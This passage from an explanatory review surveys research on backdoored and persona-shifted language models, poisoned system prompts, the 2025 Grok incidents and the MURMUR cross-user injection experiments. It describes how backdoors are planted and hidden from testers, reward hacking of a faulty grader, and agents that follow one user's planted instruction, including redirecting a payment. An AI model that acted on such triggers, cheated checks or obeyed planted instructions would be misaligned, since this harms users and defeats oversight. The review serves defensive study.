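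They also needed a distance between each prompt and the default. They ran the untrained model on 10,000 passages of web text under each prompt and averaged its activations at the last token of the input. Calling that average $\mu_\ell(s)$ for prompt $s$ at layer $\ell$, and writing $s_\emptyset$ for the default context without an added system prompt, the distance is

$$d(s, s_\emptyset) = \frac{1}{|L|} \sum_{\ell \in L} \left[1 - \cos\left(\mu_\ell(s), \mu_\ell(s_\emptyset)\right)\right]$$

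where $L$ is a band of middle layers. The distance is zero when the two averages point in the same direction.

Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned 120 models, covering four behaviours, 15 prompts and two base models. The other behaviours were shorter reasoning, agreeing with a user's wrong answer, and reward hacking, which here meant writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem. The further a prompt was from the default before training, the narrower the behaviour was afterwards. The average correlation across the four behaviours was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. (The paper's abstract uses the word "similarity", but the experiments measure distance.) Zhao and colleagues advise using distance only to rank contexts, because it can't predict how far a given behaviour will spread.

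The correlation could have some other cause, so the researchers also changed the distance deliberately. They took a prompt describing a playful mentor and trained the model to answer under it exactly as it would by default, using web text unrelated to the four behaviours. This cut the distance from 0.0221 to 0.0014. When they then taught the model behaviours under the mentor prompt, narrowness fell from 18.5 points to −0.1 for reward hacking and from 26.0 to 5.6 for agreeing with wrong answers, but only from 61.9 to 51.3 for goblins. In a control, they aligned two personas unrelated to the mentor. The distance hardly changed, but narrowness for agreeing with wrong answers still fell to 16.9, so some of that drop probably comes from the extra training itself.

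It is less clear that the distance is between personas. A forum post, *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*, offers a simpler explanation for why behaviours stay in one context. Any consistent pattern in the training data, such as a fixed system prompt or a repeated phrase, can lead a model to learn a behaviour only for inputs that contain the pattern. Whether the behaviour spreads would then depend on how easily the model can tell the training context from others. Zhao and colleagues' distance reflects any difference that a prompt makes to the activations, and their prompts include a string of random characters that doesn't describe a persona. Training a model to give default answers under the mentor prompt also teaches it to ignore that prompt, which could explain the later spread without involving personas.

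An experiment by Zhao and colleagues gives better support for a shared default. They tested which part of the input the learned behaviour depends on, using activation patching, which replaces a model's activations at chosen positions with those from another run. They restored the untrained model's activations in the trained model, either at the system prompt or at the short header that marks the start of the assistant's reply and is the same in every context. Narrow behaviours depended more on the system prompt, while behaviours that had spread depended more on the header. In one model that had learned reward hacking under the helpful-assistant prompt, restoring the header's activations at a single layer cut the rate from 72% to 46%.

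### Confining a behaviour to its trigger

Zhao and colleagues also planted backdoors with four kinds of trigger. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice, each with the trigger in the system prompt. They then asked the model general questions unrelated to finance, with either the trigger or one of five other system prompts, and counted misaligned answers.

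| Trigger | Plain training, trigger present | Plain training, trigger absent | With regulariser, trigger present | With regulariser, trigger absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random code | 60.7% | 49.3% | 61.3% | 4.6% |
| Specific date | 60.8% | 40.3% | 59.5% | 2.1% |
| Rare persona | 67.0% | 27.7% | 61.1% | 2.4% |
| Number string | 57.1% | 48.8% | 68.8% | 3.3% |

In Zhao and colleagues' plain training, every example had the trigger, so nothing taught the models to behave normally when it was missing. They gave misaligned answers so often without the trigger that ordinary testing would have exposed them. This happened least with the rare persona, as the Persona Hierarchy Model would predict. The triggers that Souly and colleagues planted separated triggered from normal behavior much more cleanly, probably because their training data also contained examples of refusing when the trigger was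 absent.

The last two columns show the effect of persona-preserving regularisation, which adds a penalty to the training objective:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{task}(\theta) + \mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{KL}\left(f_0(\cdot \mid s_\emptyset, x)\,\|\,f_\theta(\cdot \mid s_\emptyset, x)\right)\right]$$

The first term rewards the model $f_\theta$ for learning the task. The second is a penalty that grows as the model's answers in the default context drift from those of $f_0$, the model before training. The penalty applies only in the default context, but it also prevented most of the spread to other contexts. In the goblin example, the rate under other prompts fell from 50.5% to 6.1%, while the rate under the training prompt was 64.0%. This raised narrowness from 9.6 to 57.9 points.

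A company could use this penalty to keep a specialised habit out of the rest of an assistant's work. It could also suit developers who train triggers on purpose, to prove that they own a model or to lock a capability behind a password, because they want the behaviour to appear only with the trigger. But the penalty also hides malicious backdoors. A tester who didn't know the trigger would see misaligned answers in 2% to 5% of cases instead of 28% to 49%, while the backdoor would fire about as often as before. Good results in ordinary tests are therefore weak evidence that a model from an untrusted source has no backdoor.

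In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the penalty nearly eliminated the bad behaviour even in the training context. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a faulty grader, which the model could satisfy by supplying its own empty test. With standard training, the model cheated in 42% to 55% of its answers, depending on the prompt, including 53.6% under a prompt that told it not to cheat. With the penalty, it cheated in at most 0.2%.

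Their explanation is that the model has to happen on the exploit before the grader can reward it, which is the same obstacle Rando and Tramèr's dishonest annotator faced. The penalty makes the model less likely to find the exploit.

An ordinary penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point in the training context, also ended the cheating. The new penalty may preserve more of what the model learned. Under the training prompt, accuracy rose from 38.0% to 44.2% with the new penalty and to 40.7% with the ordinary one. With three training runs and 150 test problems, the ranges around 44.2% and 40.7% overlap, so the advantage is plausible but not well established.

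Ordinary training settings seem to offer much less control. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, looked at spread between subjects instead of system prompts. They fine-tuned five models to give unsafe or flattering answers on one subject and tested them on others. The rates in the two subjects followed a simple relation:

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{other}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{trained})$$

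The function $\Phi^{-1}$ stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so the points fall roughly on a straight line. A smaller slope $\beta$ means the behaviour in the other subject grows more slowly as the trained behaviour gets stronger. The points for different models fell on much the same line. When Mukherjee and colleagues predicted one model's rates from the other four, the median $R^2$ (1 is a perfect prediction) was 0.94 for flattery and 0.67 for unsafe answers.

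In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model examined most closely, two common ways of restraining training changed the slope by no more than 0.13. Weaker training reduced the spread mainly because the model learned less of the behaviour. Training only the last three layers helped limit the spread of unsafe answers from medicine to home repairs, with a slope of 0.37, compared with 0.63 for training only the first three. Flattery spread to new subjects almost completely whichever layers were trained.

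### Triggers whose effect is missing from the training data

Zhao and colleagues' training data contained bad advice that a reviewer could have found. But with an inductive backdoor, the training data never show what the trigger will do, and the model infers it. The term comes from Jan Betley and colleagues' *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025). In one experiment, fine-tuning a model on a few harmless facts about a historical figure, none of which identified him, led it to adopt his persona when answering unrelated questions. A reviewer checking the facts one at a time would have had no reason to reject any of them.

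Berczi, Kim and colleagues followed up this work in a preliminary forum post, *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on normal answers and 90 biographical facts about Hitler that were marked with a tag. When the tag was present, the model identified itself as Hitler 60% of the time.

Placing the facts in the context window, without any training, also produced the effect. Llama 3.3 70B identified as Hitler in half of its answers after about six facts. Although the facts concerned things like daily habits, its average alignment score on five unrelated questions fell from about 92 to 53 out of 100. On a broader set of 38 questions, the score fell less, from about 91 to 74.

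When Berczi and colleagues mixed tagged facts about Hitler with untagged answers from a normal assistant, the model took on the Hitler persona almost every time a question had the tag and stayed closer to its default otherwise. Swapping the tags reversed the pattern. Text alone can therefore create a persona with a trigger, which makes it more plausible that such a persona could be stored in an assistant's memory.

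The researchers explain this as a matter of evidence adding up. Their formula, in logarithms of odds, is roughly

$$\log O(\text{persona} \mid \text{data}) = \text{prior} + \Delta_{SFT} + \Delta_{ICL}$$

The prior is the model's initial leaning towards a persona, $\Delta_{SFT}$ is the push from fine-tuning, and $\Delta_{ICL}$ is the push from text in the context window. If the two pushes work on the same scale, normal answers in the context should be able to cancel a persona that came from training. This partly worked for a version of GPT-4.1 trained without tags, where normal answers recovered 68% of the lost alignment after two passes over the training data, but only 14% after five.

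Normal answers cancelled the tagged persona only when the tag was used, reducing the rate of the Hitler identity from 60% to 0%. Normal answers without the tag left the persona in place, and the rate rose to 72%. Berczi and colleagues think the untagged answers strengthened the trigger, but the rise is small enough to be chance if each rate comes from 100 answers, as in their main experiments. In practice, it matters more that the untagged answers didn't weaken the trigger, because an assistant with such a trigger could behave normally with everyone for weeks without becoming any safer.

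The character has to be one the model knows well. Three of the datasets from the original work, on German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names, produced essentially no change of persona through context alone, even with 90 examples. The Terminator worked better, with the year as the trigger, because in the films he is a killer in 1984 and a protector in 1995. With the 1984 date and a single example in context, GPT-4.1 answered as the killer about 44% of the time, and the rate levelled off at 70% to 79% with more examples. With the 1995 date, the rate stayed between about 2% and 8%.

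### How a trigger's signal travels through the layers

In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced a harmless trigger through the whole of Gaperon-8B, a research model with 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. During training, the model's developers had planted the trigger, a three-word Latin phrase that makes the model continue English text in French.

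Kulumba and colleagues again used activation patching. They ran the model once with the trigger and once with noise in its place, then restored the activations from the first run one component at a time. For each run they calculated LD, the average score the model gave to French words minus the average it gave to English words. The share of the effect that a component restores is

$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{LD_{patched} - LD_{corrupt}}{LD_{clean} - LD_{corrupt}} \times 100$$

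Typical scores are 5.5 for the clean run and −0.9 for the corrupted one, so a component that raised the corrupted run's score to 3.1 would account for about 62% of the effect.

Attention heads move information between positions in the text. In layers 3 to 7, early in the model, they gather the pieces of the trigger at the last position, where the model predicts the next word. Each of the many heads involved accounts for at most about 3% of the effect. The order of the trigger's three words usually matters little. Five of the six possible orders worked at least 96% of the time, and only the complete reversal dropped to 69.8%. But scrambling the nine tokens that make up the words mostly broke the trigger.

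From layer 8 to layer 30, the model mainly carries the signal forward at the last position. Kulumba and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect French or English from the activations at each layer. Through most of the middle and later layers, the classifiers detected English, even though the model was already carrying the signal to switch to French. Disrupting the last position at any layer stopped the switch, but could also make the model write nonsense. Attention at layer 17 seemed to contribute about 22% of the effect, but this varied so much between prompts that the researchers couldn't say what it does.

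At layer 31, a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately, turns the signal into a preference for French words. This block accounts for about 62% of the effect.

Kulumba and colleagues describe the signal in the middle layers as orthogonal (at right angles) to the model's ordinary direction for French. Their appendix weakens that claim, because they found no stable direction for French between layers 16 and 29. The safer conclusion is only that their classifiers missed a signal that was there.

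If persona triggers work the same way, a monitor that watches the middle layers for a change of character might not detect one until the last moment. Two findings give some reason to think they work differently. Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona feature in the middle layer of GPT-4o, and the behaviours that Zhao and colleagues trained depended mostly on middle layers. However, those models were already behaving badly when the researchers examined them, and Kulumba and colleagues warn against assuming that harmful triggers follow the route they found.

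### Lost refusal or a changed character

Good evidence supports the idea that a trigger merely suppresses refusal. Andy Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that removing a single direction from a model's activations affects whether it refuses, so a trigger that suppressed that direction might be enough. Zhang and colleagues' backdoor, which was triggered by an ordinary word in the model's own reply, also fits this idea because answers to harmless requests almost always stayed normal. A switch to a different persona would probably have changed those answers too.

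Losing trained refusals can't explain the misalignment that Wang and colleagues saw. They repeated their experiment on a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, it scored 7% on their measure of misalignment, because of bad answers in a few narrow areas. After fine-tuning on wrong advice, it became about as broadly misaligned as the safety-trained version.

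Zhao and colleagues' results with four triggers also suggest that a trigger can select a different persona. The training examples contained risky financial advice, but the test questions were general ones that a person might ask in any conversation. With plain training, the models gave misaligned answers to 57% to 67% of these questions when the trigger was present. Suppressing refusal would not explain this, because it would not turn a good answer to an innocent question into a bad one.

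Lu and colleagues' steering experiment also distinguishes between the two explanations. If persona jailbreaks worked only by suppressing refusal, steering a model back towards the assistant persona should mainly have restored its refusals. Some models did refuse slightly more often, but in most cases the model still engaged with the question and gave a harmless answer. When Llama 3.3 70B was told to play an eco-extremist and asked how to disrupt businesses, it suggested vandalism and cyberattacks. With steering, it suggested boycotts and reports to regulators instead.

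Refusal and character are still connected. In another of Lu and colleagues' tests, Qwen 3 32B played a broker of inside information and kept answering unethical questions. A series of ordinary how-to questions then moved it back to its default position on the Assistant Axis, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the attempts.

Both kinds of trigger probably exist, with the training data determining which one a planter gets. Training on matched examples of refusing and complying teaches the model to change little except its refusals, while training on bad advice or a character's biography can change its persona. Some triggers may do both, since the experiments described here did not track the refusal direction and a persona direction together while a trigger was active.

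A changed character poses a greater risk to the colleague in the office example. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, a user needed money quickly and asked for ten ideas. The original GPT-4o suggested freelance work first, while the version trained on bad car advice started with robbing a bank.

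## Changed system prompts: Grok in May and July 2025

A single edit to the system prompt can change an assistant's character for everyone who uses it, without access to the model's weights. In 2025, such edits repeatedly caused public trouble for Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. Anyone on X can bring Grok into a public thread by typing @grok in a post.

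### May 2025: an edit that got round review

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed Grok's system prompt on X without authorisation. xAI said in a statement, quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025), that the change directed the bot to give "a specific response on a political topic". For a few hours that day, Grok kept bringing up false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, even when a baseball podcast asked it about a player's statistics. The editor may have wanted the instruction to apply only when that topic came up, but Grok's replies to unrelated questions made the change easy to spot.

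The replies were public, so users noticed the problem themselves. When one asked Grok why it was obsessed with the subject, it answered that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address it, according to SpaceDaily. A model can sometimes report such an instruction because the system prompt is part of its input, but it can't quote a backdoor in its weights, which isn't stored as text. A prompt doesn't normally show who approved it, though, and xAI announced the next day that this change had violated its own policies.

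xAI reversed the edit. It already had a review process for prompt changes, but this one had bypassed it, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reported. The company promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, publish its system prompts and set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock. It did not say who was responsible, as Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* points out. It had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

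### July 2025: old instructions in hostile threads

xAI published a longer explanation of the July incident, which a website called *groks instructies* reproduces. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to the code that feeds the X bot added a set of outdated instructions to its input. Staff noticed bad replies the next morning and switched the bot off on X at 3:13 p.m., about 16 hours after the update. By then, Grok had praised Adolf Hitler and repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories, and it had begun calling itself "MechaHitler".

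To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, removing parts of the input to see which ones mattered. It blamed three instructions to Grok, and Gold's CNN report, *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*, lists the same three. The first was to speak bluntly and not worry about offending people who are "politically correct". The second was to match the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third was to reply as a human would and keep things engaging.

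A reviewer could easily have approved at least two of these instructions as matters of style. None of them told Grok to answer forbidden questions, but according to xAI, they led the bot to ignore its core values to write an engaging reply, and to follow the earlier posts in a thread when it should have answered responsibly or refused. If xAI is right, an instruction about style weakened Grok's refusals without mentioning them.

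The earlier posts mattered because most requests to Grok are replies within existing threads. *Asking Grok* (2026), a study of 169,137 requests and replies, put the share of such requests at 79.8%. According to xAI, the instruction to match the tone of a post made Grok reinforce any hostility already in the thread. The hostile posts worked somewhat like a trigger, although nobody had planted them for that purpose.

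Musk partly blamed users, writing that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to be manipulated, CBS News reported. The historian Angus Johnston disputed this, pointing to offensive posts that nobody had provoked, according to KnowTechie. His objection means that the threads can't explain everything Grok wrote, though they may still have had an effect.

According to PolitiFact, xAI also edited Grok's published system prompt over the 4 July weekend, telling the bot to assume that viewpoints taken from the media are biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI removed a directive, apparently the one about political incorrectness, on Tuesday 8 July. xAI's longer explanation doesn't mention this edit. It also omits the ablation results, which might settle whether both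 changes contributed. Either way, the fault was in instructions shared by every user of the bot.

xAI says the fault was independent of the underlying language model and that no other service using Grok's models was affected. Gold confirms that people could still use Grok in its private tab while the X account was frozen. The change therefore reached everyone who called on the public bot, but not everyone who used the same model. The model's training still mattered. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that such output was unsurprising from models that start out on unfiltered online data, and that the changed instructions seemed to have encouraged it.

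Starting a new conversation wouldn't have removed the added instructions in either incident, because the software supplied them again each time. *Asking Grok* reports that 76.8% of users made only one request, so most people had no old conversation to clear. In July, a new thread might have helped a little by leaving out other people's hostile posts.

Removing the instructions worked. xAI deleted the added text, tested the bot again on simulations of the threads that had gone wrong, and turned the account back on when it published its explanation that Saturday. It also rebuilt the surrounding system, so the successful return wasn't a test of rollback (restoring an earlier version) alone. Still, nobody had to retrain the model, which might be necessary after finding a backdoor in its weights.

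Neither incident involved a secret trigger. The May instruction affected Grok's replies almost everywhere, and the July instructions were always present, though some threads led to worse replies than others. Both incidents happened on X, where strangers could compare Grok's replies in public. A pattern would have been harder to notice in a workplace, where an employee who gets one strange answer in a private chat may just assume the assistant made a mistake.

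### What experiments on poisoned prompts measured

System prompt poisoning means deliberately changing a system prompt so that the assistant behaves badly for its users. In *System Prompt Poisoning* (Guo and Cai, 2025), a poisoned prompt cut the accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on a set of mathematics problems from 93.2% to 0.8%. The effect lasted through conversations of 500 turns, and repeating the original instructions didn't undo it.

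People won't keep using an assistant that gets nearly every problem wrong, so an attacker who wants to go unnoticed needs a system prompt that does harm only when a particular subject comes up. Pham and Le (2025) tested prompts of this kind in *PARASITE*. Their attacker publishes a helpful-looking system prompt for other people to download. The model then works more or less normally until someone asks about the chosen subject, when it gives a false answer.

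In one set of tests, they chose questions each model could already answer and tried to make it answer them incorrectly. They then asked reworded versions of those questions and 1,000 unrelated ones. The scores below are F1 scores, which measure how closely the words of an answer match the correct one, with 100 as a perfect match.

| Model | Targeted questions, no system prompt | Targeted questions, poisoned prompt | Other questions, no system prompt | Other questions, poisoned prompt |
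|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61.0 | 33.4 | 66.5 | 63.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 97.1 | 32.7 | 76.3 | 66.8 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 100.0 | 28.2 | 56.4 | 44.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.1 | 34.9 | 70.3 | 50.3 |

Pham and Le describe the damage to general ability as minimal, which understates it for three of these four models. Scores on the other questions fell by about 10 points for the larger Llama, 12 for DeepSeek and 20 for Qwen. A company that ran the same ordinary questions after every prompt change would probably notice drops of that size, but it could easily miss the smaller Llama's drop of less than three points. Automatic filters that look for odd wording did not reliably detect the prompts.

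These are small, old models. The attack also worked on two commercial models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o-mini, but both are now well behind the best. The results don't show how often the attack would work on a current workplace assistant.

Both papers measured wrong answers, and Pham and Le explicitly left out harmful instructions. The closest test of lost refusals is still the small one by Zhao and colleagues, which used a malicious system prompt without a trigger. So there is separate evidence that a system prompt can contain a working trigger and that it can weaken refusals, but none of these experiments combined the two.

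A poisoned prompt can also harm people without producing a visibly bad answer. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) describes chatbots that differed from a benign version only in their system prompts, which instructed them to get personal details from users during an ordinary chat.

### Who can edit a company's shared instructions

In a company, several people may be able to write text that the assistant reads in other people's conversations. An administrator or outside supplier usually writes the system prompt. A department may keep templates, ready-made instructions that employees use to start a task. A team may also have custom instructions for its own channel or project, which Anthropic's Claude Tag offers.

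If the employee in the office example could edit the team's custom instructions, they wouldn't need to hide a message in the project channel. They could add a sentence about the client to those instructions, and every colleague's session in that channel would start with it. Starting a new chat or giving each person a private memory wouldn't remove it.

Such an edit reaches more people when the company shares the text more widely. A channel's instructions may affect ten people, while a template that five departments copy affects all five. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* extends this point to other files that shape an agent's behaviour, such as identity files, plugins and approval rules. These files can persist when the agent restarts, and if many agents get their updates from the same place, one bad change can reach all of them.

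Software teams already control changes to shared text through methods such as second-person review, in which someone other than the author has to approve an edit before it takes effect. This suits prompts fairly well because a planted condition is often a readable sentence. A reviewer who sees a new line about a client can ask what it is for and test it by asking the assistant about that client. A backdoor in the model's weights has no such line to read, so the reviewer wouldn't know what to ask.

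xAI had a review process in May, and the edit went live anyway. A company therefore needs software that blocks an unapproved edit, since a policy that asks people to get approval won't stop someone who means to ignore it. Review has limits even when nobody can bypass it. The July instructions about tone would probably have looked innocent, and Pham and Le designed their prompts to pass a manual check.

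Version history records who changed which words and when, and keeps the earlier text so it can be restored. It has to cover everything the model receives. The developer Simon Willison noticed that the line about offending people, which xAI blamed in July, didn't appear in the history of xAI's published prompts. xAI was updating the published copies by hand, and Willison urged it to publish each new prompt automatically. A company that tracks only its prompt file would also miss any text that other software adds later.

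The same gap can defeat an integrity check, which compares the text in use with the approved version. Guo and Cai recommend such checks along with regular audits. If the check covers only the stored prompt, it will miss faults in text that another program adds. Checking the complete instructions just before they go to the model should catch both unauthorised edits and accidental additions.

A change alert notifies the people responsible as soon as the live instructions change. In July, xAI's staff started investigating several hours after the update, after they saw bad replies. With an alert at 11 p.m., they wouldn't have known that the added lines were dangerous, but they would have known where to look. The alert should go to someone other than the person who made the change, and for a team's custom instructions it could go to everyone in the channel.

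When something goes wrong, restoring the last good version and then looking for the cause would usually be quicker than first working out which sentence did the damage. A poisoned template from a public marketplace is bad from the start, so there is no safe version to restore, and the company has to review the whole text before anyone uses it.

Neither Guo and Cai nor Pham and Le measured how many planted edits these controls would stop, so the case for the controls comes from the two Grok incidents and ordinary software practice.

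Rolling back the prompt also leaves in place whatever the assistant has already written. Later in July, xAI found that its newer model, Grok 4, would search the internet when someone asked for its surname. Willison recorded that the search turned up the viral "MechaHitler" meme, and Grok used the name in its answers again. xAI had to change the prompt a second time. A company that restores its old instructions may have to delete bad answers from threads, documents and saved memory before the assistant reads them again.

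## One user's instruction applied to other users: the MURMUR experiments

Changing Grok's instructions required access that most employees don't have, but anyone in a shared channel can write to the assistant, and it may keep reading those messages while it works for other people. In November 2025, Patlan and colleagues tested how often an instruction planted this way takes effect during somebody else's task. Their test framework, MURMUR, puts an assistant in a simulated group chat with an attacker and other users who don't know about the attack.

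### How the attack works and what counts as success

The assistant keeps a single transcript of everything people say to it. After $t$ turns, the transcript is

$$H_t = (m_1, \ldots, m_t), \qquad m_\tau = (r_\tau, u_\tau, x_\tau, W_\tau)$$

Each message $m_\tau$ has a role $r_\tau$ (user or assistant), a speaker $u_\tau$, text $x_\tau$, and a record $W_\tau$ of any tools the assistant used and what they returned. The attacker is one of the users and has no special access. They can send a limited number of messages through the normal interface but can't edit or delete anything in the transcript.

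The attacker wants the assistant to carry out a chosen series of actions, $S_{mal}$, while it is working for someone else. If the attacker plants the instruction at time $t_0$, the attack succeeds when

$$\exists\, u \in U_{benign},\ \exists\, t' > t_0 :\ S_{mal} \preceq \Pi_A(W_{t'}) \ \text{ and the step at } t' \text{ serves } u$$

Here $U_{benign}$ is the set of users who aren't attackers, $\Pi_A(W)$ picks out the actions from a tool record, and $\preceq$ means those actions match the attacker's pattern. In other words, at some later turn the assistant does what the attacker wanted during a benign user's task. Misbehaviour during the attacker's own task doesn't count.

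A change in what the assistant says doesn't count either, because the formula measures only tool use. If the assistant answered the colleague in the office example as a different character and wrote something it should have refused, MURMUR would score the attack as failed unless the assistant also took the chosen actions. The experiments therefore test whether one person's instruction can change what the assistant does for another, but not whether it can remove the assistant's refusals.

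A model trained to take orders only from users can ignore an instruction hidden in a document (an indirect prompt injection). That training doesn't help when a colleague, who is also a user, writes in the channel that every reminder should include a certain link. The request might be reasonable, for example if the link leads to an agenda. A filter that rejected every instruction from a user would make the assistant useless, so the assistant would have to work out whether this person may set a rule for everyone else's reminders.

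### Success rates in three simulated settings

Patlan and colleagues built their tests from existing ones for single-user agents. In the airline setting, they split each customer's request between two people. One passenger might ask how many suitcases a booking allows, while only her travel companion knows the confirmation number. The other two settings were an office workspace with email, calendars and files, and a company's Slack. The researchers paired 50 airline tasks with three attacks, 40 workspace tasks with six and 21 Slack tasks with five, for a total of 495 combinations. Another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, played the users.

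The main test ran one attack and one ordinary task at a time. The table gives the average success rate over the three settings, with and without a filter that scans messages for signs of prompt injection. The last two columns compare the attack with an ordinary prompt injection in the Slack setting.

| Model | Instruction from a user, all settings | Same, with input filter | Slack: instruction in outside data | Slack: instruction from a user |
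|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 69.4% | 43.3% | 1.9% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 51.0% | 30.7% | 3.8% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 18.8% | 6.8% | 1.9% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.9% | 56.3% | 1.0% | 98% |

The smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano, looks the safest, but probably not because it detected the attack. The attack works only if a model retains a standing rule and applies it correctly later, which a weak model may fail to do. GPT-4.1-nano's results also varied widely between settings. It followed the attacker in 3% of Slack cases and 6% of workspace cases, so its rate in the airline setting must have been about 47% if the average weights the three settings equally.

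The filter, a small classifier from the security company Protect AI, lowered the rates by between a third and about two-thirds. Patlan and colleagues argue that stricter tools, which flag any instruction in the input, would be impractical in a group chat because people give the assistant instructions all the time. The argument is reasonable, but they didn't measure how many ordinary messages such tools would block.

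The last two columns differ greatly for the two strongest models, and the workspace results look similar. There, Claude Sonnet 4 never followed an instruction in outside data but followed the attacker's message in 77% of cases. However, the two kinds of attack differ in wording as well as source. For the ordinary injections, the researchers used standard texts from a test published in 2024, and developers have since built defences against common patterns of this kind. For the messages from users, the researchers put the same goals into a new template of their own.

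The paper describes cross-user poisoning as the work of "ordinary-looking messages", but that template includes a claim to authority that an ordinary colleague wouldn't have. Some of the gap may therefore come from this false claim rather than from a user having sent the message. For the same reason, the success rates are a poor guide to what would happen if an employee asked the assistant, in their own name, to follow a new rule for everyone.

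### Why the instruction keeps working

Patlan and colleagues also ran sessions with five ordinary tasks going on at once, after the attacker had stopped writing. The attack affected at least one of the five tasks in about 59% of Slack sessions, 61% of airline sessions and 86% of workspace sessions. To see how far it spread, they calculated an attack persistence rate:

$$APR_i = \frac{|S_{\ge i}|}{|S_{\ge 1}|}$$

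where $S_{\ge i}$ is the set of sessions in which the attack affected at least $i$ tasks. In most of the sessions where the attack worked at all, it affected at least four of the five. The rate leaves out the sessions where it never worked, so the share of all sessions that went this badly is lower.

The simulated users had little chance of stopping an extra email to a stranger, because they saw the assistant's replies about their own task but not its tool records. They would have known about the email only if the assistant mentioned it. A real employee might find it in a sent folder, though perhaps not on the same day.

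The researchers also report that the average number of affected tasks rises as more tasks run at once, and they take this as a sign that the model struggles to keep the tasks separate. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because they averaged only over sessions where the attack worked. The average therefore has to be exactly one when there is one task, and it can't be lower than one when there are more.

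MURMUR attributes the persistence to chat models learning to distinguish roles but not people. Training conversations mark each message as coming from the system, the user or the assistant, so ten employees in a channel are all "user". The software can put each person's name in front of their message, but the name is just part of the text, and the model may not treat it as a limit on whom an instruction applies to.

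*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* describes the same gap. None of the interfaces it evaluated offered a separate role for each person, so the researchers had to put everyone's messages under one user role and label the speakers in the text. The paper attributes the gap to training, where a model usually learns to satisfy one person at a time and gets a single score for doing so.

Patlan and colleagues support their explanation with sessions that contained no attack. GPT-4.1 completed tasks about as reliably with three or four at once as with one, but did worse with five. Tool calls per task first fell, apparently because the model reused information it had already found, and then jumped at five tasks. This fits the idea that a crowded transcript confuses the model. The evidence is indirect because the researchers didn't train a model with separate roles for different people and check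 whether the attack stopped working.

Clearer labels alone may not be enough. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied assistants that could look up other employees' preferences as well as the current user's. The software labelled each preference with its owner, told the model who the current user was, and instructed it not to apply anyone else's preferences. Some of the failed answers the researchers examined still used another person's preference. The models included Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6, so the problem isn't confined to the older models in MURMUR.

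### Attacks on two real products

Patlan and colleagues also attacked two existing assistants, using their own Discord server and accounts so that no real users were involved. One was Continua, which joins group chats and helps with tasks such as reminders. The researchers got past its safeguards against this kind of attack, and a reminder Continua then made for another user contained the attacker's link.

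The other was ElizaOS, an open-source framework for agents that can handle cryptocurrency. When another user asked for a transfer, the agent sent the money to the attacker's account instead. The transaction the paper cites took place on Sepolia, a test network whose coins aren't meant to have any value, although the paper describes it as a transfer of "actual cryptocurrency".

ElizaOS keeps one memory for all the platforms it is connected to. An instruction planted on Discord could therefore redirect a payment that someone requested on X, where nobody had seen the original message. A company assistant that shares memory between chat and email could have the same problem, and an administrator who searched only the emails wouldn't find an instruction planted in chat.

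The shared history also helped ElizaOS a little. The agent blocked many simple attacks, and reading the record of them made it more likely to resist later attempts. Clearing the history would therefore remove some of the agent's caution along with anything an attacker had planted. Moving to a new channel had the same drawback for Shapira and colleagues' agent.

These are demonstrations, and the paper doesn't give a success rate for either product. The researchers say they were sharing their findings with the developers, who may have fixed the problems since. They name ChatGPT, Slack's Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot as assistants of the same general kind, but they could only get access to Continua and ElizaOS.

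For ElizaOS, they blame a design that lets the model's reading of the conversation authorise a payment by itself. They recommend checking where stored text came from, and whether anyone has altered it, before the agent acts on it. Such a check could stop a transfer even if the model had been fooled. It would help the colleague in the office example less, because a chat answer doesn't normally need authorisation.

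### Separating people by task

As a first defence, Patlan and colleagues tried to keep unrelated conversations apart. When someone first writes to the assistant, a small model, GPT-4o-mini, decides whether the message belongs to an existing task or starts a new one. From then on, the assistant reads only messages and tool results from people working on the same task.

With this clustering, the attack's measured success rate fell to zero in all three settings. But the share of ordinary tasks that GPT-4.1 completed also fell in two of them, from 81.3% to 66.7% in the Slack setting and from 46.7% to 44.1% in the airline setting. In the workspace setting, it rose from 72.0% to 75.1%. Patlan and colleagues attribute the losses to sorting errors, which can leave people without messages they need.

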